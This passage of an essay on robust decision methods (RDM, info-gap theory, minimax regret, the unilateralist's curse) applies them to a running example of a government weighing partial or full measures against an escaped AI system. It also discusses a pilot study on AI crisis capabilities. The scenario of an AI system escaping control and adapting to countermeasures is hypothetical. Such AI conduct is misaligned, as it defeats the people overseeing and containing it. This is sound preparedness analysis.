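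The agency then suggested eight additions, such as capturing storm water and using water more efficiently. It chose to make the plan flexible and to start early on more recycling and storage, which cut the number of expensive futures from 120 to 25. According to Kalra and colleagues, the analysis also helped win over customers who doubted climate change, who could support the plan without accepting any particular forecast.

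The water agency could adjust its plan for decades, which a government facing an escaped AI system could not do. Kalra and colleagues consider reversible decisions generally more robust, and warn that irreversible ones are especially fragile unless people can add a cheap safety margin. Copenhagen's water managers added such a margin in 2008 by planning drains for 70% more runoff than they had at the time. Extra capacity costs much less to include in the design than to add later.

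### The running example in many futures

In the running example, analysts could treat each combination of *p* and *e* as one future and spread the combinations evenly over the defensible ranges, from 0.05 to 0.9 for *p* and from 0.1 to 0.9 for *e*. The partial measure then has the lowest expected loss in about 61% of the futures, the full measure in 33% and waiting in 6%. The full measure is best only where *p*(*e* − 0.2) > 0.18, the break-even condition from the expected-value calculation.

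The 61% share does not mean that the partial measure has a 61% chance of being the right choice, because nobody has shown that the combinations are equally likely. The shares also depend on how the analysts describe the threat. Values of *p* from 0.05 to 0.9 are the same as odds from 1:19 to 9:1. If the analysts spread the futures evenly over the odds instead of the probability, many more of the futures would have a high *p*, and the full measure would be best in 55% of them without any new evidence. The boundary at 0.18 stays the same however the analysts space the futures, so it is more useful than the percentages.

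An option can also be acceptable without being the best, and officials have to define what counts as a failure. Two reasonable definitions give different rankings here:

| | Wait | Partial measure | Full measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures in which the option has the lowest expected loss | 6% | 61% | 33% |
| Futures in which its expected loss is within 100 of the lowest | 55% | 82% | 57% |
| Futures in which its expected loss is at most 500 | 53% | 65% | 69% |

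The partial measure does well when officials compare it with the alternatives, because it is cheap and seldom does much worse than they do. The full measure does slightly better when officials set a fixed loss limit of 500, because it can prevent much more damage when the threat is likely. A government that wants to avoid a bad mistake would use the second row, while one that cannot survive a loss above some level would use the third.

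The next step is to describe the failures in terms officials can discuss. If failure means being more than 100 worse than the best option, about 71% of the partial measure's failures occur where *p* and *e* are both above 0.6, and the measure fails in 96% of the futures in that region. In a model with dozens of uncertain quantities, analysts would need an algorithm to find such a pattern, a step called scenario discovery. Either way, officials can discuss whether the threat is probably real and the remedy probably works without having to agree on exact values.

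Analysts can also estimate how likely the failures would have to be to change the decision. The full measure's expected loss is 135 lower on average in the futures where it beats the partial measure, and 123 higher on average in the rest. A government that wants the lowest average loss should therefore prefer the full measure if it thinks there is at least a 48% chance that *p*(*e* − 0.2) is above 0.18. The 48% figure is rough because both averages depend on how the analysts spaced the futures.

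### Revising the options and testing them again

The tests are most useful when they lead someone to think of a better option. The partial measure fails when the threat is real and a strong remedy goes unused, and the full measure often fails because the threat was a false alarm. The government could try to avoid both failures by taking the partial measure immediately while it investigates. If investigators confirm the threat and the partial measure has not stopped it, the government would use the full measure.

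Suppose the investigation is always right, the success of one measure does not affect the chances of the other, and the full measure's efficacy falls by 0.1 during the delay. The combined plan has an expected loss of

20 + 0.8*p*[200 + 1,000(1.1 − *e*)].

The 20 is the cost of the partial measure, and 0.8*p* is the chance that the threat is real and the partial measure fails. The square brackets contain the cost of the full measure and the expected damage if it fails too. This plan comes within 100 of the best available option in almost 99% of the futures, compared with 82% for the partial measure when this plan was not among the options. The few exceptions occur when the threat is likely and *e* is below about 0.16, because the government then uses a full measure that hardly ever works.

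The result looks too good, so the analysts should also test the new plan's assumptions. The most doubtful may be that efficacy falls by only 0.1. If it falls by no more than about 0.21, the plan is never more than 100 worse than using the full measure immediately. At the earlier rate of 0.05 a day, the investigators would have just over four days. A fall of 0.5 could make the plan 306 worse. This would happen where *p* and *e* are both 0.9, so the government would have missed a good chance to stop a threat that was almost certainly real. The analysts would then look for a faster investigation or a partial measure that slows the AI down, and run the tests again.

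Officials could also revise the full measure by adding a safety margin like Copenhagen's. More backup power in hospitals and more supplies in cities, for example, would reduce the harm from a network shutdown. If that harm were halved from 200 to 100, the full measure would beat both waiting and the partial measure in 57% of futures instead of 33%, not counting the cost of the preparations.

Like most of the earlier rules, these tests leave out futures that nobody has thought of. They can also mislead if the chosen futures are a biased selection. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that the US government used for national emergency planning in the 2000s were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities toward that threat, according to Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*.

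### A pilot study of AI crisis planning

In a pilot study published in August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues used ideas from RDM to examine what a government should be able to do in an AI crisis. They think governments rely too much on ranking threats by likelihood, and give the example of the UK's national risk register. Pandemic flu was at the top of the register from 2008 to 2020, but the resulting preparations did not allow for a disease that spreads through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did.

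To vary their scenarios, the researchers chose four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they picked three yes-or-no features and looked for a scenario to fit each combination. For loss of control, the features were whether access to the AI was concentrated in a few hands, whether the harm was tangible, and whether the AI had improved itself.

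They then listed 65 capabilities, such as containing an AI system where it is in use. For each scenario, raters judged whether the government would need the capability, whether it could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rated its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. The researchers used the ratings to compare five decision rules, each of which counts the scenarios in which a capability passes a test:

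- "No-regret" requires the capability to be at least partly effective without severe side effects.
- "Decisive-only" requires it to change the course of the crisis, again without severe side effects.
- "Do-no-harm" requires it to be at least partly effective and to have no side effects beyond money and effort.
- "Load-bearing" requires it to be at least partly effective and to have no realistic substitute.
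- "Worst-case" is the same as load-bearing, but counts only the most severe scenarios.

The rankings were nearly the same under most of the rules. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top almost every time. If this result is reliable, a government could start building these capabilities before deciding how cautious to be.

Under the decisive-only rule, by contrast, mobilizing institutions passed in only 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system in use passed in 32%, more than any other capability. This exception matters most for a last resort, which a government would consider only if it needed something decisive. The other four rules also agree in part because they share the same minimum requirement, that a capability be at least partly effective. The pilot is therefore better evidence for improving coordination early than for any view about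 when to use drastic containment.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, the team rated 12 of 13 capabilities as indispensable, so lacking any one of the 12 could ruin the response. If a government had a 90% chance of having each one ready, and these chances were independent, it would have only a 28% chance of having all 12 ready.

Mengesha and colleagues do not put much weight on these figures. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and describe the ratings as underpowered. They made the ratings themselves instead of asking a large panel of experts, and they call their judgments of what would work informed guesses where no government has ever acted. They also point out that leaving the scenarios unweighted gives more weight to types of crisis that appear more often in the collection. Their method shows which capabilities to hold, but not when to invest in them.

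### How wrong the estimate can be

RDM requires analysts to choose a range of futures to test. Info-gap theory is meant for cases in which they have a best estimate but cannot say how far off it might be. It grew out of Ben-Haim's work on the reliability of mechanical structures, according to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*. An analysis has four parts:

- The estimate is the analysts' best current value for each uncertain quantity.
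- The horizon of uncertainty, *h*, is how far the true values could be from the estimate. Nobody knows how large it is.
- The critical loss is the largest loss that the decision-maker can accept.
- The robustness function gives, for each option and each critical loss, the largest *h* at which the loss is still certain to stay within the limit.

An option with a robustness of 0.1 will meet the requirement as long as no estimate is wrong by more than 0.1. For a given critical loss, the decision-maker should choose the option with the highest robustness.

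In the running example, the estimates after the second report are *p* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.5. Suppose each could be wrong by up to *h*. The worst case is that the threat is more likely and the full measure less effective than the advisers think, which gives these expected losses for values of *h* up to 0.2, where *p* reaches 1:

- Waiting: 800 + 1,000*h*
- Partial measure: 660 + 800*h*
- Full measure: 200 + 1,000(0.8 + *h*)(0.5 + *h*), which equals 600 + 1,300*h* + 1,000*h*²

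The full measure starts ahead, with an expected loss of 600 against 660. But its loss rises faster as the estimates get worse, because it depends on *e* as well as *p*. The two lines cross at *h* = 0.1, where both measures have an expected loss of 740. The table gives the robustness of each option:

| Critical loss | Wait | Partial measure | Full measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Cannot meet it | Cannot meet it | 0 |
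| 660 | Cannot meet it | 0 | 0.04 |
| 700 | Cannot meet it | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 740 | Cannot meet it | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 800 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

If the government cannot accept an expected loss above 700, it should choose the full measure, because the partial measure leaves less room for error. If it can accept an expected loss of up to 800, the partial measure is more robust.

In *Policy for Environmental Change*, Ben-Haim describes two general features of such results. First, an option has no robustness when the limit is set at its own estimated loss, because any error in the wrong direction would push the loss over the limit. If an adviser promises an expected loss of 600 from the full measure, that promise holds only if the estimates are exactly right or wrong in a helpful direction. Second, robustness trades off against ambition, so a government that insists on a smaller loss can tolerate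 less error in its estimates.

Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, calls a choice like this an innovation dilemma. One option looks better but is much less certain, as with a new vaccine or an untried farming technology. If the familiar option will clearly meet the need, people should keep it, and if it clearly won't, they should try the new one. Under the first estimates, with *p* at 0.3, the running example poses no dilemma because the partial measure has both the lower estimated loss and the greater robustness.

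Estimates can also be wrong in a favorable direction. Ben-Haim defines opportuneness as the smallest error in the estimates that would make some unusually good result possible. An expected loss as low as 400 would require an error of 0.18 for the full measure and 0.33 for the partial measure. Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to break ties, so a government with a critical loss of exactly 740, at which the two measures tie, could choose the full measure.

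The East Bay Municipal Utility District, a water agency in Northern California, used info-gap theory to decide whether to build a new pipeline crossing to the island of Alameda or strengthen an old one. The island's 75,000 residents get their water through four pipelines that an earthquake could break. The agency set a clear requirement that one crossing survive an earthquake and a second return to service quickly. Kalra and colleagues report that engineers asked how wrong their failure probabilities could be before the chance of keeping one crossing open became too low, and how wrong their repair times could be before people went without water for too long.

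An acceptable loss is harder to define in an AI emergency, and officials may care more about the chance of a disaster than about the average loss. If the estimates are right, the chance that a threat occurs and isn't stopped is 64% with the partial measure and 40% with the full measure. If the government sets a limit on that chance and ignores the losses the measures themselves cause, the full measure is more robust at every limit from 40% up to 80%. The choice of requirement can therefore matter as much as the estimates.

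Analysts also have to decide how to compare errors in different quantities. The calculation above allows *p* and *e* to be wrong by the same amount, but the advisers may know much less about an untested remedy than about the threat. If *e* could be wrong by twice as much as *p*, the lines would cross at a loss of about 695 instead of 740. A government with a critical loss of 700 should then choose the partial measure.

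### The dispute over info-gap theory

The sharpest critic of info-gap theory is Moshe Sniedovich, a specialist in operations research, the mathematical study of decisions. In *Fooled by Local Robustness* (Sniedovich, 2012), he called it incautious to use the theory's measure of robustness under severe uncertainty. He has argued this for years, often harshly, and has two main objections.

One problem is that the method tests options only around the estimate. Analysts widen the range around it until they find the first failure, then stop. Engineers have long used a similar measure, the radius of stability, to check how small disturbances affect a system whose normal state they know. But under deep uncertainty, Sniedovich (2022) points out in *Review 2-2022*, the estimate may be little better than a guess. In that case, the true value is no more likely to be near the estimate than anywhere else,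 and an option that does well close to the estimate may do badly over most of the possible range.

In the running example, a search near the estimates and a search of the whole range can lead to different choices. With a critical loss of 700, the full measure is more robust around the estimates, at 0.07 against 0.05. But over the whole range of defensible values, the partial measure meets the requirement in 94% of cases, compared with 90% for the full measure. These percentages assume that the values are spread evenly across the range, so they do not prove that the partial measure is the better choice.

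The recommendation also depends on the starting estimate. If the advisers had begun with *p* = 0.6 instead of 0.8, both measures would have had an expected loss of 500, and the partial measure would have been more robust at every critical loss above 500. Two agencies that start from different estimates could therefore get different recommendations from info-gap theory, just as they could from expected value.

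Ben-Haim replies in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult* that using an estimate does not make the theory local. People's confidence in an option should extend as far from the estimate as the error the option can tolerate, which may be very large or small. Whether that robustness is large enough is one of many judgments analysts have to make.

This is a good reply when the robustness is large. If the government could accept an expected loss of 820, for instance, no error in *p* or *e* could make the partial measure fail the requirement, because its expected loss is 820 even when the threat is certain. But the reply is weak for the choices in the table. Informed people could defend an *e* as low as 0.1, which is 0.4 below the estimate, while the highest robustness in the table is only 0.18. By Ben-Haim's own standard, advisers should not be confident in either measure at those limits. They should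 always report the robustness figure along with the ranking, because the most robust option may still not be robust enough.

Sniedovich's other objection is that info-gap theory is maximin, the worst-case rule, under another name. In a 2011 entry in his *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, he claims to have proved this formally in 2008. The idea can be put as a game in which the decision-maker chooses an option and a horizon *h*, and an opponent then picks the worst values within that horizon. If the loss stays within the limit, the decision-maker scores *h*, and otherwise nothing. To get the best guaranteed score, the decision-maker chooses the most robust option and its largest safe horizon, which is the same choice info-gap theory recommends.

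Ben-Haim replies that the two methods answer different questions. Someone using a worst-case rule asks how bad the worst case is, so they have to know where the possibilities end. Someone using info-gap theory doesn't need to know this, because they ask how wrong the estimates can be. He says the two methods sometimes agree and sometimes don't.

Sniedovich seems right about the mathematics, but relabeling info-gap theory as maximin proves less than he suggests. The score in the game is the size of the tolerable error, while ordinary maximin uses the loss itself. Applied to the losses in the running example, maximin favors waiting, but info-gap theory never does at the critical losses in the table. The objection does undermine the claim that info-gap theory avoids worst-case reasoning, because analysts still consider a separate worst case for each horizon.

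Ben-Haim also argues that the most robust option is often the one most likely to meet the requirement, even when nobody knows the probabilities. For example, at a critical loss of 820, the partial measure is certain to succeed, so no other option can have a better chance. He says this link holds in many important situations but not all, and cites evidence of similar strategies among foraging animals and investors, whose bad bets competition would weed out. This only weakly supports using the method in an AI emergency, because a government would use the full measure once, whereas animals forage many times. Also, in the example with a limit of 700, the more robust option was not the one that met the requirement most often.

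Some users of the theory have tried to answer the first objection by adding an assumption. According to Sniedovich (2011), *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, the flood-risk researcher Jim Hall and a co-author wrote in 2009 that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate. That would justify starting the search at the estimate, but it would also mean that analysts have some knowledge of probabilities, which they were supposed to lack. In an AI emergency, advisers who can defend the assumption should probably state the probabilities they have in mind, even roughly.

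Others have accepted the description of info-gap theory as local and compared it with methods that cover the whole range. Roach, Kapelan and colleagues (2016) chose it for *Comparison of robust optimization and info-gap methods for water resource management* because it contrasts with a method that assesses robustness globally.

### RDM and info-gap theory on the same problem

In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012) used both RDM and info-gap theory to examine how quickly to cut greenhouse gas emissions when the climate might change abruptly. Lempert had helped to develop RDM and Hall had written about info-gap theory with Ben-Haim, so the team had experience with both methods.

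Sniedovich describes a draft in which the researchers compared four strategies in a modified version of DICE, a model of the climate and the economy. They added the possibility that a major Atlantic current would collapse, at great economic cost, if carbon dioxide passed an unknown threshold. They tested 2,662 combinations of values for the uncertain quantities.

The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. Both represent uncertainty as a set of possible futures and favor strategies whose performance depends little on which future occurs. But they differ in the order of their steps, how they treat gains and losses, and how they use incomplete information about probabilities. Hall, Lempert and colleagues concluded that these differences raise important questions about when to use each method. One study with four strategies cannot show how often the methods would agree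 on other problems, especially those in which an option can be used only once.

The draft also said that neither method gives a strict ranking of decisions, and that both are meant to help people understand the trade-offs. Sniedovich objects that others describe info-gap theory differently, and quotes several of its users, including Ben-Haim, who tell decision-makers to choose the most robust option. The two descriptions are easier to reconcile than he allows, because info-gap theory does rank options once someone has fixed the critical loss, but the ranking can reverse when the critical loss changes, as it does at 740 in the running example. Officials who have not agreed on a critical loss therefore get a set of curves to discuss rather than a single recommendation.

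His more practical complaint is that the researchers did not need to search outward from an estimate, because with only four strategies and 2,662 combinations they could have checked every case. The same is true of the running example, where a spreadsheet can cover the full ranges of *p* and *e* in seconds. Info-gap theory is more useful when advisers cannot agree on any limits, as with the damage that a capable AI system might do. They could then ask how far from 1,000 the loss from an unstopped threat would have to be before their recommendation changed. After the second report, it would change only if the loss fell below the break-even value of 750.

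## What to do when the methods disagree

In the running example, the rules between them recommend all three options:

| Rule | First estimates (*p* = 0.3) | After the second report (*p* = 0.8) | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss | Partial | Full | The estimates being roughly right |
| Maximin | Wait | Wait | Any chance at all that a remedy fails |
| Lowest worst expected loss | Partial | Partial | The lowest defensible *e* |
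| Minimax regret | Full | Full | The highest defensible *e* |
| Lowest chance of losing 1,000 or more | Full | Full | Counting a loss of 1,200 as no worse than 1,000 |
| Within 100 of the best option in most futures | Partial | Partial | The range and spacing of the futures |
| Expected loss of at most 500 in most futures | Full | Full | The same, and the limit of 500 |
| Info-gap robustness | Partial | Full if the critical loss is below 740, partial if it is above | The estimates and the critical loss |

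Asking why particular pairs of rules disagree is more useful than counting the rows. Counting would not settle the matter, because several rules share assumptions and anyone could add another rule.

After the second report, a government that minimizes its expected loss would use the full measure, and one that minimizes its worst expected loss would use the partial measure. The two governments differ in how much they trust the estimates of *p* and *e*.

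The worst expected loss and minimax regret rules use the same ranges but depend on opposite ends of the range for *e*. Evidence that narrowed this range at either end could make them agree. Both rules would favor the full measure if *e* were known to be above 0.4, and the partial one if it were known to be below 0.7.

Maximin and the rule about the chance of catastrophe differ in how they count a failed remedy. Under maximin, officials must above all avoid the loss of 1,200 that follows if the full measure fails. Officials who count every loss of 1,000 or more as a catastrophe ignore the extra 200, so they see little reason not to try the measure. Ignoring the extra 200 makes sense if the disaster would leave nothing for the remedy to damage, but less sense if survivors would need the hospitals and networks that the remedy had shut down.

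### Polluting a lake that may tip

*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) compares expected utility, the precautionary principle and three robust approaches on a single problem. A town wants development, which adds phosphorus to its lake. If the phosphorus passes an unknown threshold, the clear water suddenly turns cloudy, sometimes irreversibly.

ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), an exercise for a university course, sets out the model. If *X* is this year's concentration of phosphorus, next year's is

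0.2*X* + natural inflow + the town's pollution,

plus another 0.25 if *X* has reached the threshold, because a cloudy lake recycles phosphorus. The natural inflow averages 0.1. Each unit of pollution brings the town a benefit of 1, and each cloudy year costs it 10.

Whether the town can undo its mistake depends on where the threshold is. If the town stops polluting, a cloudy lake settles at a concentration of about 0.44. The lake then recovers if the threshold is 0.9 but stays cloudy if it is 0.3. The town believes the threshold is between these values, probably near 0.8. Its measurements become accurate only as the lake nears the threshold, so the town has to let the lake get dangerously close to find out where the threshold is.

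The town chooses a starting level of pollution, a limit on yearly increases and a safety margin. The strategy that is optimal if the town fully trusts its best estimate starts at 0.31 and would bring the lake to about 0.51. That is safe if the threshold is near 0.8 and disastrous if it is 0.3. The course exercise compared this strategy with a very cautious one that starts at 0.01. The optimal strategy did better by about 8 when the threshold was 0.9 and worse by about 293 when it was 0.3. If these were the only two possibilities, the town would need to be about 97% confident in the higher threshold (odds of about 37 to 1) to choose the optimal strategy. These figures are rough because the exercise does not fully reproduce the original study.

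Lempert and Collins tested three robust approaches. One is to weight the results by trust in the best estimate, which gives up some performance in the expected case to be less sensitive to wrong assumptions. The others are to look for acceptable results over a wide range of futures and to keep options open. All three identified similar strategies as the most robust. Lempert and Collins concluded that a robust strategy may be preferable to an optimal one when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough different options.

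*Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* also used a lake problem and found that the strategy with the highest expected utility could deteriorate severely. It adds that a single utility score can hide the trade-off between clean water and economic benefits.

The condition about having enough options may explain why the rules agree less in the running example. The town can always pollute a little less, while the government has only three options, two of which cost very different amounts.

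The government can still calculate how confident it must be in its estimates to justify the full measure. After the second report, the full measure's expected loss is 60 lower than the partial measure's if the government's estimates are right, but 270 higher if the most pessimistic estimates are right (*p* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.1). If the government weighs only these two cases, it should use the full measure if it is at least 82% confident in its own estimates. Few advisers could justify that much confidence in an untested remedy.

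### When precaution stops paying

Brozović and Schlenker (2007), in *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management*, found that greater uncertainty calls for greater caution only up to a point. In their model, a manager maximizes expected utility from a lake-like system that can cross a threshold in either direction, depending partly on random shocks.

Their formula gives how far below the target the manager should aim. The target is the level the manager would choose knowing which side of the threshold the system would be on. With their parameter values and a threshold of 0.8, the target is 0.68. If shocks are typically about 0.05, the manager should aim 4% below the target. This rises to 23% for shocks of 0.3, then falls to 11% for shocks of 1.

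When shocks are small, the lake is unlikely to cross the threshold anyway, so cutting pollution gains little. With medium shocks, a crossing is plausible and a cut noticeably reduces the risk. When shocks are very large, they determine the outcome almost regardless of what the manager does, and a large cut costs more than it is worth. Brozović and Schlenker found a similar rise and fall when the manager was unsure where the threshold was.

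Brozović and Schlenker's explanation of this result also applies to an AI emergency, because a precaution is worth taking only if it lowers the chance of disaster enough to outweigh its downsides. In the running example, the full measure is worse than waiting when *p* times *e* is below 0.2. The result is still not a general argument against precaution in an AI emergency. Brozović and Schlenker note that the manager would presumably have an even stronger reason to avoid an irreversible threshold.

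Not knowing *e* is therefore not in itself a reason to hold back. If *e* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the full measure has the same expected loss as if *e* were known to be 0.5. Uncertainty counts against the measure when it lowers the average value of *e*, for instance because the advisers realize they have overlooked several ways the measure could fail.

The model also shows how advisers with the same goals can disagree. Until they know more, some regulators want immediate pollution cuts and others want no costly ones. Brozovic and Schlenker (2011) explain in *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold* that both groups may accept the same objectives and the same model, and differ only in their initial uncertainty. In an illustration from the 2007 paper, learning more would justify extra precaution for people who started out very uncertain and less for those who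 started out fairly sure. Two agencies could therefore read the same new report on an escaped AI system, and one could reasonably become more cautious while the other became less so. They would need to compare their ranges of uncertainty as well as their best estimates to find out why.

### A sound rule or a rule of thumb?

Philosophers disagree about whether robustness is a good basis for decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad examined robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that gives acceptable results over the widest range of possibilities. It could be a norm, which defines what makes a choice right, or a rule of thumb, which people follow because it usually leads to good choices. A rule of thumb needs a track record, and Mogensen and Thorstad point out that there is hardly any for policies whose effects take generations to appear, so they looked mainly at whether robust satisficing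 makes sense as a norm. It also has no track record for last-resort measures against AI.

The rule may depend on the probabilities it is meant to avoid. Someone has to decide how much each future counts before saying that an option does well in "more" of them, and giving them equal weight looks a lot like calling them equally likely. Savage argued that probabilities about probabilities reduce to ordinary ones. For example, an adviser evenly split between *p* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.8 in effect holds *p* = 0.55, and could use that to calculate an expected loss.

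Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible reply, though they are unsure how persuasive it is. When evidence is poor, perhaps no single probability is the correct one, so weighting the probabilities in a defensible set would not mean judging how likely each is to be correct. This reply does not help when analysts count futures instead of probabilities, because exactly one future will happen.

Officials should count the cases in which an option is good enough, rather than those in which it is best. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the choice to an election in which each defensible estimate has a vote. If only first choices count, similar options can split the vote. The partial measure has the lowest expected loss in 61% of the futures and the full measure in 33%. Suppose an adviser divides the partial measure into two almost identical versions, each slightly better than the other in half of that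 61%. Each version would then be best in about 30% of the futures, and the full measure would come first.

Approval voting, in which each estimate votes for every option that is acceptable on that estimate, avoids this if the standard for acceptability is fixed. It does not if the standard is based on regret, because adding an option can then change which of the others are acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad also think a fixed standard suits catastrophes better. If a change in the climate made Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, nobody's choice would involve any regret, but it would still be a catastrophe.

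In the running example, this argument supports a fixed limit on the expected loss, such as 500, under which the full measure narrowly beats the partial one. But under a fixed limit, expected losses of 510 and 1,010 are equally unacceptable, which is hard to defend when the difference could be many lives. Mogensen and Thorstad do not claim to have settled the question, since some other voting method might be better than approval voting.

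The philosopher John Broome gives a simpler answer, which is to keep using expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". Probabilities that reflect all of an adviser's uncertainty already include the possibilities that the evidence does not rule out. This answers the usual objection that the best choice under one guess could be disastrous under others. An adviser who thinks *e* could be 0.1 or 0.9 should include both values in the calculation, not just 0.9. The expected loss of 600 after the second report can include an even chance that the full measure hardly works.

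Broome's answer seems right for one person who has considered all the important possibilities. It is less helpful to officials who cannot agree on probabilities, and it does not help anyone notice possibilities they have missed. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* proposes a way to combine the two positions. Even if the right action is always the one with the highest expected value, calculating expected values may not be the best way to find it. People who love their families, for example, generally treat them better than people who calculate the value of each kind act. The paper argues that methods such as RDM and info-gap theory are rules of thumb suited to institutions, which decide in groups and often face high stakes.

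On this view, RDM is a way to find the assumptions that matter and think of better options, and its occasional disagreement with expected value does not refute either method. RDM is also slow and expensive, so a government would have to do most of the work before an emergency.

### Checking, improving and recording the choice

When methods disagree, a government can first check whether the disagreement changes what it should do now. It can then look for a new option that does well under more of the rules, and record the value judgment that remains.

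Many disagreements disappear at the first step. Under the first estimates, an adviser who minimizes the expected loss and one who minimizes the worst expected loss both recommend the partial measure, so they don't need to settle their disagreement yet. After the second report, they recommend different measures, one of them irreversible, so their disagreement affects the decision.

For the second step, the government already has a candidate in the combined plan from the robustness tests, which adds the full measure only if the threat is confirmed and persists. If *e*′ is the full measure's efficacy after the delay, the expected loss of this staged plan is

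20 + 0.8*p*(1,200 − 1,000*e*′).

Suppose again that the delay reduces efficacy by 0.1, so that an *e* of 0.5 becomes an *e*′ of 0.4. The staged plan then does better than any single step on most of the tests:

| Test | Best single step | Staged plan |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, first estimates | 260 (partial) | 212 |
| Expected loss, after the second report | 600 (full) | 532 |
| Chance of losing 1,000 or more, after the second report | 40% (full) | 38% |
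| Largest regret | 270 (full) | 144 |
| Futures with an expected loss of at most 500 | 69% (full) | 81% |
| Worst expected loss | 740 (partial) | 884 |
| Worst outcome | 1,000 (wait) | 1,220 |

Info-gap theory favors the staged plan too. After the second report, the plan is more robust than either measure alone at every critical loss from 532 up to 820, so the government no longer has to decide whether its limit is above or below 740.

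The plan fails the test of worst expected loss because *e* might be only 0.1, in which case the full measure would be useless after the delay. The government can reduce this problem by dropping the second step if it learns that *e*′ is below 0.2, since the full measure would then cost more than the damage it prevented. The disagreement does not affect the first decision, because officials who want only the partial measure and those who want the staged plan would give the same order today. They could use the delay to learn more about *e*.

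Whether the plan is worthwhile depends heavily on how much efficacy is lost during the delay. At *p* = 0.8, it is better than using the full measure immediately only if *e*′ stays above about 0.29. If efficacy falls by 0.05 a day, it reaches that level in about four days. If an AI system learned enough from the partial measure to halve the full measure's efficacy, *e*′ would drop to 0.25 at once. The plan's expected loss would then be 628, and the government should have used the full measure at the start.

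The full measure could also be less effective than expected after the partial measure fails, even if the AI learned nothing. In the earlier example of equally likely weak and strong systems, the full measure usually fails against strong ones. Suppose the partial measure stops 40% of weak systems and no strong ones, which still averages 0.2. If it fails against a real threat, the system is probably a strong one, and the full measure's chance of working falls from 0.5 to 0.4 even without a delay. A delay that lowered this chance by another 0.1 would remove almost all of the plan's advantage.

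Errors in the investigation do less damage. If investigators miss 10% of real threats and wrongly confirm 10% of false ones, the expected loss after the second report rises from 532 to about 549, which is still below 600. The staged plan is therefore a good choice when the partial measure is quick and reveals little to the AI, but not when it gives the AI a warning and several days to respond.

The remaining disagreement is about values. Lempert and Turner (2020) observe in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support* that people may disagree about what the problem is as well as how to solve it, and that the usual tools of risk analysis compare choices under only one description of the problem. A security official may see the problem as stopping an AI system, while a health official sees it as keeping hospitals running. For the health official, a loss of 200 may already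 be a catastrophe. After the second report, the chance of losing at least that much is 64% under either the staged plan or the partial measure alone, and 100% if the government uses the full measure immediately. Both officials could therefore support the staged plan without agreeing on what they most want to prevent.

Someone who follows maximin would still reject the staged plan, because its worst outcome, a loss of 1,220, is the worst of all. After the second report, waiting carries an 80% chance of losing 1,000, while the staged plan carries a 38% chance of losing 1,220 and otherwise loses at most 220. No evidence can prove the preference for waiting wrong, but most people would probably give it up once they saw these figures.

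If the staged plan is too slow, the government may have to choose between the two measures immediately. At *p* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.5, the full measure is better only if an unstopped disaster would be worse than a loss of 750. Officials who order the full measure should record why they judged the disaster to be worse than that, along with the estimates they used. Anyone who later disputes the decision can then see whether they disagree with the evidence or with the judgment about how much harm was acceptable.

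## Settling who may act, and preparing beforehand

The decision methods all assume that a single government makes the choice. In a real emergency, several governments, agencies or companies might be able to act, each with its own estimates of *p* and *e*. The outcome then depends on the most convinced of them if any can act alone, or on the most doubtful if all have to agree.

### One party acting alone

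Suppose that five parties could each release counter-AI software without asking the others, and that releasing it would be a mistake. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be right. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%. That leaves about a 41% chance that at least one of them releases the software.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can happen even if everyone cares only about the common good. When each party acts on its own judgment, the action goes ahead more often than it should. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the winner's curse in auctions. The winning bidder valued the item more highly than everyone else did, and so may have paid too much. Similarly, the party that uses a last resort is likely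 to be one that overestimated its benefits.

A party that understands the problem can correct for it. Suppose that at the outset the action is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that each of the five parties judges correctly 90% of the time. A party that judges the action to be right would be 90% confident on its own evidence. But if the other four had the same chance to act and did not, they probably judged it to be wrong, and the fifth party's confidence should fall to one in 730. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that rational agents largely escape the curse. In an emergency, though, an official may assume that the others are holding back because they are slow or timid, and so learn nothing from their inaction.

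Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a principle of conformity, under which each party gives up some independence and acts more as the whole group would. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that, as Bostrom and his co-authors concede, the historical record does not support this principle. This objection is fair against a general rule, since many useful inventions and disclosures came from people who did not wait for permission. It is weaker against a rule for last resorts, because nobody can undo an electromagnetic pulse the way other people can correct many kinds of mistake.

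### How many officials should have to agree

Requiring several approvals is the obvious safeguard, but it creates the opposite danger that agreement comes too late or never. Suppose five officials vote on the full measure. Each has a 10% chance of approving it if the threat is not real, and an 80% chance of approving it in time if the threat is real.

| Approvals needed | Chance of acting on a false alarm | Chance of failing to act against a real threat |
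|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

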